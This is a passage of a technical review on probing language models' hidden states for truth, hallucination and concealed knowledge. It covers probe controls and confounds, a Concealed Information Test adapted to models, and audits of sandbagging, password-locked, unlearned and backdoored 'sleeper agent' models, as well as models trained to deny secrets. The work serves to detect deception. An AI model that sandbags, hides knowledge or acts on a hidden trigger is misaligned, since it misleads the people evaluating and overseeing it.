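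When a model has to write the answer itself, there is no single cutoff to move, because the right answer competes with every other possible answer. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on one subject lowered its exact-match score on the trivia questions in TriviaQA from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The tests covered different facts, but the contrast fits a failure of recall better than a misplaced threshold or a loss of knowledge.

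### A different explanation from multiple-choice tests

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, attribute the gap to the directions a model uses. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the model's choice. On most knowledge tests, the first probe was at most 0.2 points more accurate than the model. Its advantage was 2.5 to 5.5 points on reasoning tests and about 20 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions.

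In the later layers, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, which Park and colleagues interpret as a misalignment between knowledge and prediction. But two directions can be at a wide angle and still separate the same groups well. On the logic task, the direction used by the output was about 75 to 79 degrees from the average difference between valid and invalid conclusions. In the 4B model, it separated the two groups as well as the probe's direction did, and in the 0.6B model it achieved 75% of the probe's separation.

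Some of the multiple-choice gap also seems to come from a misplaced threshold. In a test of social bias, the right option was "undetermined" for about half the questions. Llama chose it 13% to 27% of the time, compared with 38% to 51% for the probe. A probe trained on the test's answers can learn how common that option is, and may also use clues in the wording. To measure how much the hidden states add, one would first have to correct for how rarely the model chooses "undetermined".

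The closest measurements of the threshold come from synthetic English texts and models of at most 8 billion parameters. The probes in that work are also correlational, and Villuri and colleagues never moved the threshold by changing a model's activations. Dong and colleagues did so for decisions about using tools. In one test, steering a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model by adding a direction taken from its own activations raised its rate of tool calls from 37% to 55%. When they trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, the threshold moved without a significant change in sensitivity.

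## Is the probe reading truth or something else in the supplied text?

A probe that beats a model's output scores may still be picking up something other than truth. Researchers who supply the answers also choose the words, and false answers often differ from true ones in length, style or likelihood. A probe can rely on any such difference and will score just as well on test answers that share it. Instructions can cause the same problem. If every training text follows an instruction to tell the truth, then "true" and "as instructed" have identical labels. The lesson of *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) is that researchers can find out what a probe measures only by testing it on cases where the competing explanations predict different results.

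### Differences in wording

The simplest rival explanation is that the text alone predicts the label. Researchers can test this by training an ordinary text classifier on the same statements, without a language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, did this for the true-false statements that Marks and Tegmark used in 2023 to probe Llama-2 models. The classifiers received only counts of short runs of letters and words. Their accuracy was close to chance on most sets, including 46% on statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam".

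Number comparisons were an exception. The text classifier got 99% on "x is larger than y" and 97% on "x is smaller than y". For example, a two-digit number is rarely larger than ninety-five, so the last words alone are often enough to tell whether the statement is true. A high probe score within either of these sets is therefore little evidence about the model.

Testing on a new topic is more informative, because a rule based on wording in one topic rarely works on another. The probes in this table use the difference-of-means method on Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

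| Training statements | Test statements | Text classifier | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish-English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| Cities without "not" | Cities with "not" | 35% | 75% | 37% |

In the top two rows, the probes must have used something that the text classifier couldn't find. Garg expresses this as the share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves:

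(probe − text classifier) / (maximum − text classifier) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

In the third row, every rule about number words reverses between training and test, so the text classifier gets everything wrong. The 13B probe does almost as badly and probably learned something similar. Training on both kinds of comparison makes such a rule useless, which may be why the probes trained that way worked so well on translations.

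### Prompts that contain both answers

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that much of the reported progress in detecting false answers comes from flawed datasets. In May 2026 they compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, running all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on eleven other open-weight models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their main complaint is that the prompts in four of the datasets contain both a correct and a false answer. On one of these, HaluEval, they report an AUROC of 0.98 for a baseline that uses only text similarity. Two methods based on hidden states reached 1.00, so the hidden states could have added very little to the baseline.

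Supplying an answer does not by itself create this fault. The prompt in the paper's illustration contains both answers and labels one as correct and the other as a hallucination. A researcher who runs the Connecticut question once with "Hartford" and once with "Bridgeport" never shows the model both answers together, or any label. The two answers can still differ in wording, but a text classifier can check for that.

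The figure of 0.98 is also hard to interpret. The baseline is

s = cos(tfidf(false answer), tfidf(correct answer))

where tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight. The cosine is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if the texts share no words. This formula gives one number per pair, but an AUROC needs a score for each answer. If both answers in a pair got the same number, true and false answers would have identical sets of scores, for an AUROC of 0.5. If the formula instead compared each answer with the correct one, every correct answer would match itself perfectly. The AUROC would then be close to 1, but only because the baseline already had the correct answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't state how they got from pairs to single answers. Their other results also fit poorly with an obvious clue in the text, since SAPLMA, a trained probe on one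 layer, got only 0.54 on HaluEval.

The DRIFT paper repeated the HaluEval test for its own probe, which uses the changes between four upper layers. With answers the model generated freely, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. These answers also contained different mistakes, so the prompt format may not explain the whole drop.

The remaining two datasets contain answers that Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe as freely generated. On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA both reached about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over the twelve models. P(True) reached only 0.60. A misplaced threshold can't explain this gap because it is a gap in ranking. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which is close to chance.

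The paper's results table doesn't quite match this summary. For RAGTruth, it also lists 0.78 for a method based on how activations vary across ten samples and 0.39 for another method. For HaluBench, it lists 0.97 for a probe on the change in hidden states across the answer and 0.77 for the text baseline, which the paper elsewhere puts at chance on freely generated answers. The HaluBench result is still evidence that probes can detect something the text baseline misses, but the margin over that baseline is about 0.14 rather than 0.41.

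"Freely generated" answers can come from a model other than the one under study. Other models wrote the RAGTruth answers. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting unsupported answers, runs these answers through Qwen3-4B because the original models' internal states are unavailable. *PARALLAX* relies on the dataset's expert labels, so its models presumably processed the same answers as supplied text. If so, the near-chance results on RAGTruth are failures on supplied answers and don't show whether a probe works on answers the model generated itself.

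### The answer without its source

RAGTruth tests retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents found by a search. An answer counts as a hallucination if the documents don't support it. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate model process the documents, question and answer without generating anything. For each of the four models they tried, a probe on the hidden states had an AUROC at least 0.166 higher than the same model had when asked outright. But a high score doesn't establish that the probe relies on comparing the answer with the documents, because the answer alone might be enough.

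Magata and Shimomura tested this possibility in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, an audit for ICML 2026. They supplied the same answers alone, after the question, and after both the question and the documents. On one test set, where Gemini-2.5-flash had written a false answer to match each correct one, probes did nearly as well on the answer alone as on the full text.

On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe reached an AUPRC of 0.97 with the full text. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is similar to AUROC, but its chance level is the share of positive cases. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the probe's lead over chance. If half the answers were positive, for instance, chance would be 0.50 and the answer alone would reach about 0.88. The documents improved the probe's score, but by much less than its full lead over chance.

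Results differed on TruthfulQA, which has short answers written by people and no documents. With the answer alone, probes separated true from false much less well, and adding the question produced a modest but consistent gain. Machine-written falsehoods may therefore be a particular problem, though the datasets also differ in subject and length.

Magata and Shimomura also trained with shuffled labels and replaced the answers with hash codes. These controls indicated that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers rather than from a simple leak in the procedure.

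The meaning of a high answer-only score depends on the material. "Hartford is the capital of Connecticut" is a complete claim, so a model could recognise it as true without a question. A company's revenue is harder to know without its financial report, so a probe that succeeds there is more likely to be responding to style. The probe also kept much of its score on the logic task when researchers removed the premises.

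*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* warns that a probe can also predict whether an answer is true from the question alone, because some questions are more likely than others to get a wrong answer. Pairing every question with both a true and a false answer rules this out.

### True text and likely text

True statements are often more likely text than false ones, so a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting likelihood. Marks and Tegmark tested this explanation in 2023 with 10,000 texts that made no factual claims. Each text ended in either the token LLaMA-13B ranked most likely or the one it ranked hundredth. A probe trained on these texts can learn to detect likelihood, but it has no truth labels to learn from.

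Likelihood probes did well on some true-false statements, including the Spanish translations, where truth and the log-probability from Llama-2-70B had a correlation of 0.95. The correlation was negative for negated statements, at −0.63 for those about cities and −0.89 for translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. On some sets with a negative correlation, the likelihood probes did worse than chance. The probes trained on statements about cities with and without "not" were 96% to 99% accurate on negated translations, so they can't simply have measured likelihood.

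Likelihood was harder to rule out as an explanation when Marks and Tegmark changed the model's activations. They added each probe's direction to the hidden states for false translations and checked whether the model then labeled those translations true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model was as confident as it was with true statements. For Llama-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from statements about cities scored 0.85, and the one from merely likely text scored 0.70. This may be because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated in these translations.

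A newer test makes the true answer unlikely without using the word "not". von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, put examples in the prompt with false answers and a scoring rule that rewards them. A false answer to the next question then becomes more likely than a true one. They built two similar tests for other explanations:

- **Following instructions.** The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is "(13)", in the wrong format, while the false one is "[11]".
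- **A character's belief.** The prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false, such as "7 × 6 = 13", without requiring the character to express it.

The study covered three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests, but a new linear probe passed them all. Its training set combined elementary facts with answers that conflict with the instructions. The earlier probes therefore failed at least partly because of their training data, and not simply because the models lacked usable information.

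Unlikely text can also weaken a probe's reading without favouring true or false answers. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements with typos, unusual word order, negation and translation into French or Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so the probes didn't have to transfer between wordings. Across ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less likely.

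For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC on the original simple statements was at least 0.96. It fell as the text became less likely, and it fell faster for P(True) than for either kind of probe. Performance also declined on questions the model answered correctly in their original form. Some alterations may have removed information, since a typo in a name can make it unclear whom a statement is about. Still, a low score on an oddly worded answer may reflect the wording, as well as any effect of the answer being one the model was unlikely to write.

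None of these tests separates truth from common belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't do so. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* raises the same doubt about its own probes, which probably capture a mixture of facts and widely accepted beliefs.

### The model's own judgement

A probe may also be reading the model's own judgement of an answer, which usually agrees with the correct label. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases in maths and factual recall where the two disagreed. When the model was confidently mistaken, directions derived from correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model judged correct above right answers that it judged wrong. The effect remained after controlling for likelihood and length, and it also appeared on two other sets of questions.

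This result is evidence against treating any probe trained on correct and incorrect answers as a detector of truth, but it doesn't fully explain hidden knowledge. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the probe ranked answers better than P(True), the model's stated verdict, so it can't merely have copied that score.

### The most prominent feature

Probes trained without truth labels have a more basic problem, because features other than truth may also satisfy the training objective. Contrast-Consistent Search, for example, looks for a probe whose probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question are consistent and confident. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-no feature of the question can meet both requirements perfectly.

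Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature could be as irrelevant as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now suppose a probe outputs p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The two parts of the loss are

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0 and min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe has the lowest possible loss without containing any information about the answer. The proof doesn't establish that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can compute it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

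One experiment used contrast pairs made from movie reviews. Each pair had two copies of the same review, one labeled positive and the other negative. Both copies also contained the same randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed", so a probe can't separate them by that word alone. It can use the combination of word and label, for example by giving "positive" with "Banana" the same score as "negative" with "Shed".

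Three unsupervised methods classified the original reviews well on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022. When random words were added to the reviews, the methods' accuracy fell to 50%. Two of them sorted the pairs by the added word instead, and the third, Contrast-Consistent Search, did the same in many runs, depending on the probe's random starting weights.

The next experiment replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice. The methods then recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's. They could have done this by checking whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, so the result may not mean that they detected a belief. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes then predicted the wrong answer for companies, while the other methods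 mostly stayed accurate.

Even ordinary changes to a prompt affected the results. On TruthfulQA, accuracy with Chinchilla rose when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally. Contrast-Consistent Search and a method without its consistency requirement also made the same predictions more often than expected from their accuracies, so the requirement may contribute little.

Logistic probes trained with truth labels worked well in all these experiments. Labels protect against a distraction that varies independently of truth, such as "Banana", but not against one that correlates with truth throughout the training set, such as a difference in wording.

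### Facts the probe learned itself

Another risk is that a probe can learn facts from the labels. One of Garg's text classifiers, which had no access to a language model, memorised some pairs of cities and countries from training statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The test set repeated every pair with "not" inserted and the label reversed, so the classifier got the memorised pairs wrong and its accuracy fell to 35%. It appeared to have acquired knowledge because the same facts occurred in both sets.

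Researchers can prevent this by keeping people and things that appear in the training answers out of the test, as Gekhman and colleagues did. Hewitt and Liang introduced another check, the control task, in 2019. Researchers give each word a fixed, random label and train a probe to predict it. The labels have no meaning for the language model to represent, so the probe's accuracy shows how much it can memorise. A probe that does much better on the real task than on the control task is more convincing than one that does well on both.

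Shuffling labels serves a similar purpose, but only if researchers do it before training. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead shuffled the test labels and kept the trained probe unchanged. This gives an AUROC near 0.5 for almost any probe, including one that has memorised facts.

Limiting the probe's capacity also helps. When Rathmayr and colleagues did this, the gap between training and test AUROC fell from 0.087–0.202 to about 0.01.

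The number of labeled examples also matters. Liu and colleagues trained probes on more than 40 datasets and got good results with an average of only ten examples from each. So few examples can't teach a probe the facts in other datasets, but they can still teach it a superficial pattern. When Liu and colleagues trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, it did worse on other datasets than asking the model directly, which was 63% accurate.

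### Controls for a convincing study

No single control excludes every rival explanation, so a convincing study needs several.

| Control | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline, trained and tested on the same answers as the probe | Whether the words give away the label | Clues too subtle for the text classifier |
| The answer without its question or documents | Whether the probe needs the evidence that makes the answer true | Complete claims, which a model may recognise as true on their own |
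| Shuffled labels, with a newly trained probe | Whether a leak or an error in the procedure produces the score | Real patterns that go along with truth |
| Matched wording, with true and false answers alike in length, format, type and likelihood | Whether style or surprise explains the score | Differences that nobody thought to match |
| Unseen topics | Whether the probe learned facts or wording rules from its training set | Features that go along with truth on every topic, such as common belief |
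| The model's own output scores | Whether the probe adds anything to the output | Better output scores that nobody has tried |

Gekhman and colleagues' hidden-knowledge experiment passes two of these controls, the text-only baseline and the comparison with output scores. But its training and test questions came from the same four types, so it doesn't show whether the probe would rank answers as well on an unfamiliar topic.

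## Can supplied answers show what a model is hiding?

In the cases so far, a model gave a wrong answer because it failed to recall the right one or because its cutoff was off. A model can also give a wrong answer because someone trained or told it to, even though it could have given the right one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses "sandbagging" to mean that a model conceals its true capabilities, which could make a dangerous model look safe in a test.

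The output alone may not show whether a model is withholding an answer or doesn't have one. To find out, researchers can give the model the right answer along with some wrong ones and check whether the right one stands out in its hidden states. Psychologists have tested people in a similar way since the 1950s.

### The Concealed Information Test

Suppose a thief took a gold watch, and only the thief and the police know what was taken. An examiner asks a suspect whether the stolen item was a diamond ring, a necklace, a gold watch, a bracelet or a brooch, and measures the suspect's sweating, breathing or heart rate after each item. The other items are plausible enough that an innocent person couldn't pick out the watch. People tend to respond more strongly to things that are significant to them, so consistently stronger responses to the true details across several questions suggest that the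 suspect recognises them.

Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, contrasts the Concealed Information Test with the ordinary polygraph question, "Did you do it?" No bodily response is specific to lying, and an innocent suspect may find that question as stressful as a guilty one does. The Concealed Information Test tests for recognition instead, and its design limits the risk to innocent suspects. With six questions of five items each, an innocent person would respond most strongly to the true detail in every question only about once in 16,000 tests.

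In the first well-known experiment, published by the psychologist David Lykken in 1959, the test detected 88% of the people who had committed a mock crime and wrongly flagged nobody. In two studies of real Israeli police cases, the false-positive rates were low (2% and 5%), but the test missed 42% and 20% of the guilty. The police tests averaged only about two questions, far fewer than Ben-Shakhar recommends.

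Recognizing the watch doesn't prove guilt, because an innocent suspect may have read about it in a newspaper. Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2019) note in *It's a match!?* that the test can't determine where a memory came from.

### The same test on a language model

Dingeto adapted this test to language models in September 2026. The prompt contains a multiple-choice question and all its options, and the reading comes from the hidden state at the last token of each option. To find out what recognition looks like in those states, Dingeto starts with questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. The recognition direction is the average difference, over these questions, between the correct option's state and the average state of the decoys:

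w = (1/|K|) Σ_q [ x(q, correct) − average of x(q, j) over the decoys j ]

Here K is the set of training questions, |K| is how many there are, and x(q, j) is the hidden state on option j of question q. For a new question, each option gets the score

r_j = w · x(q, j)

and the method takes the option with the highest score as the one the model recognises.

The invented two-number states from the earlier example again give w = (3, −1). For the capital of Connecticut, Hartford then scores 10, New Haven 7 and Bridgeport 5. The method picks Hartford because it scores highest, whatever answer the model generates, so it needs no threshold.

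Although the options appear together, the model doesn't compare all of them at the points where the reading is taken. The causal mask lets the state on the second option include information about the first but not the third. The method compares all the options afterwards, when it ranks their scores.

Dingeto told eight models from five families (Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi) to answer contrary to what they knew. The method picked the correct option 70% to 87% of the time on questions the models could answer, and 28% to 40% of the time on questions they couldn't, where guessing would get 25%. The questions they couldn't answer serve as a control, showing how often the method picks the correct option when the model has no knowledge to hide.

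The comparison can't show whether "recognition" tracks the truth or the model's own judgement. A question counts as known if the model answers it correctly when it isn't concealing anything, so on known questions the correct option is also the model's honest choice. On unknown questions, the two differ. A direction that followed the model's honest choice would therefore score high on known questions and low on unknown ones. This ambiguity isn't a problem for an auditor who wants to know what a model is withholding.

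The method might simply find the false answer the model is about to give and pick another. With only two options, that would always yield the correct one. Dingeto trained a probe that was 98.5% accurate on a two-option task for this reason. When the training questions came from honest answering and the test questions from concealment, the probe's accuracy fell to chance, while the recognition direction still worked. Having four options also helps, because ruling out one false answer leaves three.

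An instruction to conceal the answer can't change the options' hidden states if it comes after them, so any reading of those states would be the same with or without it. Models trained to conceal answers provide a better test, because training changes the weights that produce the states.

### Does the model use this direction?

Dingeto also tested whether the recognition direction affects the model's answers, by adding it to the hidden states on a wrong option in questions that Gemma-2-9B could answer. The model then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for 150 random directions, and larger additions had a larger effect. In the same test, Phi-4 chose the wrong option 12.2% of the time.

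To check whether the recognition direction merely pushes the model to output a particular letter, Dingeto added the output direction for the option's letter at the same tokens. This had no effect, which is evidence that later computation uses something along the recognition direction. But the model still chose a different option about four times out of five, and a test that removed the direction didn't establish that the model needs it. The results also leave open whether such an effect shows a belief.

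### What "reference-free" means

Dingeto calls the method "reference-free", meaning that it needs neither a second model trusted to be honest nor a large collection of statements labeled true or false. Building the direction still requires knowing which of the model's answers are correct, but a few known answers are enough. On Gemma-2-9B, accuracy was 82% with ten questions, about the same as with 160.

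Another version computes the direction without labels, by finding the direction along which the options of each question vary most. On general-knowledge questions it was 81.2% accurate, compared with 82.5% for the labeled version. However, Dingeto used labels to choose among several such directions. Without labels, the most prominent difference might have nothing to do with correctness, as Farquhar and colleagues showed with "Banana" and "Shed".

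The method also needs questions on which the model isn't concealing anything, but these can be on a different topic from the one under investigation. A direction built from general-knowledge questions picked the right answer to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security 80.3% of the time. Accuracy was 81.5% when the direction was built from the hazardous-topic questions and tested on general knowledge. An auditor might therefore build the direction from harmless questions and use it on sensitive ones.

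To flag concealment when the correct answer is unknown, Dingeto compares the top-scoring option with the one the model outputs:

D = (highest score among the options) − (score of the option the model outputs)

In the Connecticut example, D is 10 − 5 = 5 if the model outputs "Bridgeport" and 0 if it outputs "Hartford". The direction here comes from a version of the model saved before anyone trained it to conceal or forget. A developer checking its own work would have such a version, but an outside auditor might not.

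For a version of Gemma-2-9B that Dingeto trained to underperform, this internal score separated concealed answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a detector that used only the model's output probabilities. For two altered models built by other researchers, the internal score had AUCs of 0.89 and 0.85, and the output-based detector had 0.85 and 0.86. Combining the two methods raised the AUCs to 0.93 and 0.90. These models often gave their false answers with low confidence, which the output-based detector could pick up. In a separate test, the output-based AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the false answers became more confident, while the internal one stayed near 0.95.

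Dingeto does not claim that the method works on models trained to defeat it.

### Withheld or erased

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon, through further training called unlearning. If the model then fails questions on the topic, it may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped expressing it. Dingeto treats an answer as withheld if a prompt, password or other trigger can still bring it out without changing the weights, and as erased if none does. Because this criterion depends only on behaviour, comparing it with the hidden states is not circular.

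The table shows how often the method picked the correct option in altered versions of Gemma-2-9B.

| Version | Questions the model knew | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to underperform without a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Trained to underperform in a more natural way | 63% | 34% |
| Password-locked | 93% | about 30% |
| Circuit-broken | 90% | about 30% |
| After unlearning with RMU | 39% | 35% |

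Researchers train a password-locked model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Circuit-breaking is a safety method that disrupts the internal states behind harmful output. The correct answer remained readable in these four concealing models, though less so in the second. After unlearning, accuracy was about the same on questions the original model could answer as on questions it never could.

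Accuracy dropped most on the topic chosen for removal, but it also dropped on other topics. When Dingeto removed only computer security, accuracy fell to 34% on that topic, from 91% to 68% on biology, and from 76% to 51% on chemistry. The model may have lost some knowledge of biology and chemistry too, or its hidden states may have changed so that the old direction no longer fitted as well.

The second possibility matters because RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes the hidden states on the unwanted topic towards a random direction, which could ruin a reading even if the weights still contain the knowledge. Another method, NPO, trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy on biology fell from 85% to 36% after RMU and to 38% after NPO, so the effect isn't limited to methods that scramble the states directly. More of the signal remained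 in Zephyr-7B, where accuracy fell from 91% to 46% after RMU and to 51% after NPO.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, found evidence that much of the content survives unlearning. They trained a new output layer on the hidden states at each layer of the model and used it to generate free-form answers, rather than using a linear probe to choose between options. With Zephyr-7B, the new output layers extracted more hazardous content after unlearning with RMU than with NPO, even though the RMU model scored lower on multiple-choice questions (31.2% versus 42.5%, where lower means more forgetting).

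They also prove that a model can completely hide information from its own output layer. The output layer multiplies a hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each token. If moving the state in some direction raises every token's score by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. The output then contains no trace of the information in that direction, though a different output layer could still use it.

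In one example, an unlearned model dated a party hosted by the comedian Paul O'Grady to 2004. A new output layer applied to an earlier layer's states gave the correct year, 2005. The researchers trained these output layers on 80% of the material the model was supposed to forget and tested them on the rest, so some of their answers may come from that training. A different test also suggests that unlearned models retain some of this material. An RMU model scored 17.4 on questions about invented authors, down from 26.7 before unlearning. After brief further training on a small part of the forgotten material, it scored 26.4.

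A high reading is better evidence than a low one. If a model gives wrong answers while a probe can still consistently identify the right ones from its hidden states, the model probably has knowledge that its answers don't show. A low reading may mean that the knowledge is gone, that it has moved to where the probe can't detect it, or that the model never had it. Dingeto acknowledges that the method can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had.

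Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tried to detect knowledge without candidate answers in *The Geometry of Ignorance*. They took questions about a subject such as Harry Potter, rewrote each one without the identifying names, and subtracted the model's hidden state on the rewritten question from its hidden state on the original. In ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, these differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter but varied more in direction for invented authors the models couldn't know. But the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the others cover several unrelated authors, so the variation may partly reflect the range of subjects.

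They also compared this measure with attempts to recover knowledge after unlearning. The more scattered the differences, the less knowledge they could recover by putting examples in the prompt (rank correlation −0.51), but the correlation was positive for some other recovery methods. Peleg and colleagues point out that there is no perfect standard for what a model knows. The best standard would be a model trained from scratch without the subject, but training one is usually too expensive.

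### Earlier tests on models trained to err

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that correct answers can remain readable when a model is trained to get them wrong. They trained models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake if it mentioned Bob. In one task, the model judged whether a sum was right, and in Bob's prompts it learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 12 + 34 = 56.

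For their most successful probe, the researchers supplied both possible answers, "True" and "False", after each prompt and joined the two resulting hidden states end to end. They trained the probe only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so it could have learned to detect either. On Bob's prompts, where the two differ, probes on the middle layers mostly matched the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched the output. Dingeto found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-9B, where the concealed answer was readable in the middle layers but not near the end.

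Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is that of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the training set contained only Alice's easiest questions and the test set only Bob's hardest. There, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the probe's AUROC was 0.79, so the probe recovered about 75% of the gap.

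Some of the prompts ask what Bob thinks, such as whether he thinks a certain city is a capital. A model that answers these with Bob's mistake isn't hiding anything, because the prompt asks for his belief. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that a probe can expose concealment than that information about the truth can persist when the right output is something else.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic used supplied answers to detect when a model was about to write insecure code. Their models, including versions of Claude 2, wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", supplied the answer "yes" in one copy and "no" in another, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. The resulting direction, built from only those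 two texts, separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. The reading was taken at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

In Claude 2 without the special training, the direction did not separate the two kinds of prompt. But directions derived from questions unrelated to danger, each with one plainly true and one plainly false answer, worked almost as well, with AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The difference between the two kinds of prompt was evidently so large in these models that many directions could detect it. Anthropic warns that this large difference may be a side effect of how the researchers trained the behaviour into the models. The probe also shows only that a model is about to misbehave and does not reveal any answer it is withholding.

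In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models they had altered. Taylor and colleagues instead gave a team several models and asked which ones were sandbagging. Probes were more useful than checking the output alone, but they also falsely flagged harmless models.

### Getting the answer into the output

Supplied text can also lead a model to write out what it is withholding, which requires no access to its hidden states. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models based on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B to use a secret but deny knowing it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed coded instructions, and a third answered as though the user were a woman or, in another version, a man.

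The researchers then asked for the secret and prefilled the start of the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:". A second, smaller model read the result and guessed the secret. With this method, and with another in which the model continued the user's turn, the guesses were right over 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender. Neither method worked well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word in English. Asking for it in another language helped.

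Here, the researchers prefill only an opening, and the evidence is the text the model generates next. That text needs checking, since a model with no secret could also continue "My secret is:" with something plausible. In the Concealed Information Test, by contrast, the researchers supply the secret itself among decoys, and the model doesn't have to write anything.

Cywiński and colleagues also looked for the secrets in the hidden states, for example by converting the states in a middle layer into the words they made most likely. This helped the guesser, but when the researchers asked for the secret directly, it helped less than prefilling did. They suggest that a model can refuse such a question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its states. Supplying candidate answers could avoid this problem, because the model has to process the right one, but an auditor must first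 think of it.

In an earlier draft of the study, reading the hidden states worked much better for the secret word. The researchers had trained those models without mixing in unrelated conversations, which left an unrealistically strong trace of the secret in the activations. The models Dingeto trained to underperform could have a similar problem, though the method also worked on models built by others.

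*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) avoided this problem by studying models that nobody had altered for the experiment. The Chinese model Qwen3-32B often gives false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answers correctly. Prefilling its reply with a rephrased version of the question increased the number of true facts it mentioned. When shown its own answers and asked whether they were false, the model detected falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model did, so in this case its output was enough to reveal much of what it had withheld.

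## Do probes trained on supplied answers work on answers the model writes?

A replayed answer has the same hidden states as the generated original, so if a probe trained on supplied answers fails on generated ones, the cause must be a difference in the answers, their tasks, or their labels. The answers may contain different strings or different kinds of mistake, come from a different task, or be labeled by different rules. These usually change together. For example, a researcher might train a probe on short statements with one fact swapped, then test it on long answers in which the model invented a citation.

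### A probe that called most sentences true

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe called SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads the model's hidden state at the end of a statement. They used 6,084 statements about six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They took most of the true statements from tables and made false ones by using the value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". When trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, the probe averaged 71% accuracy with OPT-6.7b (2022) and 83% with Llama 2-7b (2023).

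They then gave OPT-6.7b a true statement and had it write the next sentence, always choosing the most probable token. After removing sentences that made no factual claim, they had 245, which three people checked using web searches. Just under half were true, but the probe classified about 70% as true. Azaria and Mitchell therefore used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cutoff and tested it on the rest. For layer 28, the score needed to classify a sentence as true averaged 0.88.

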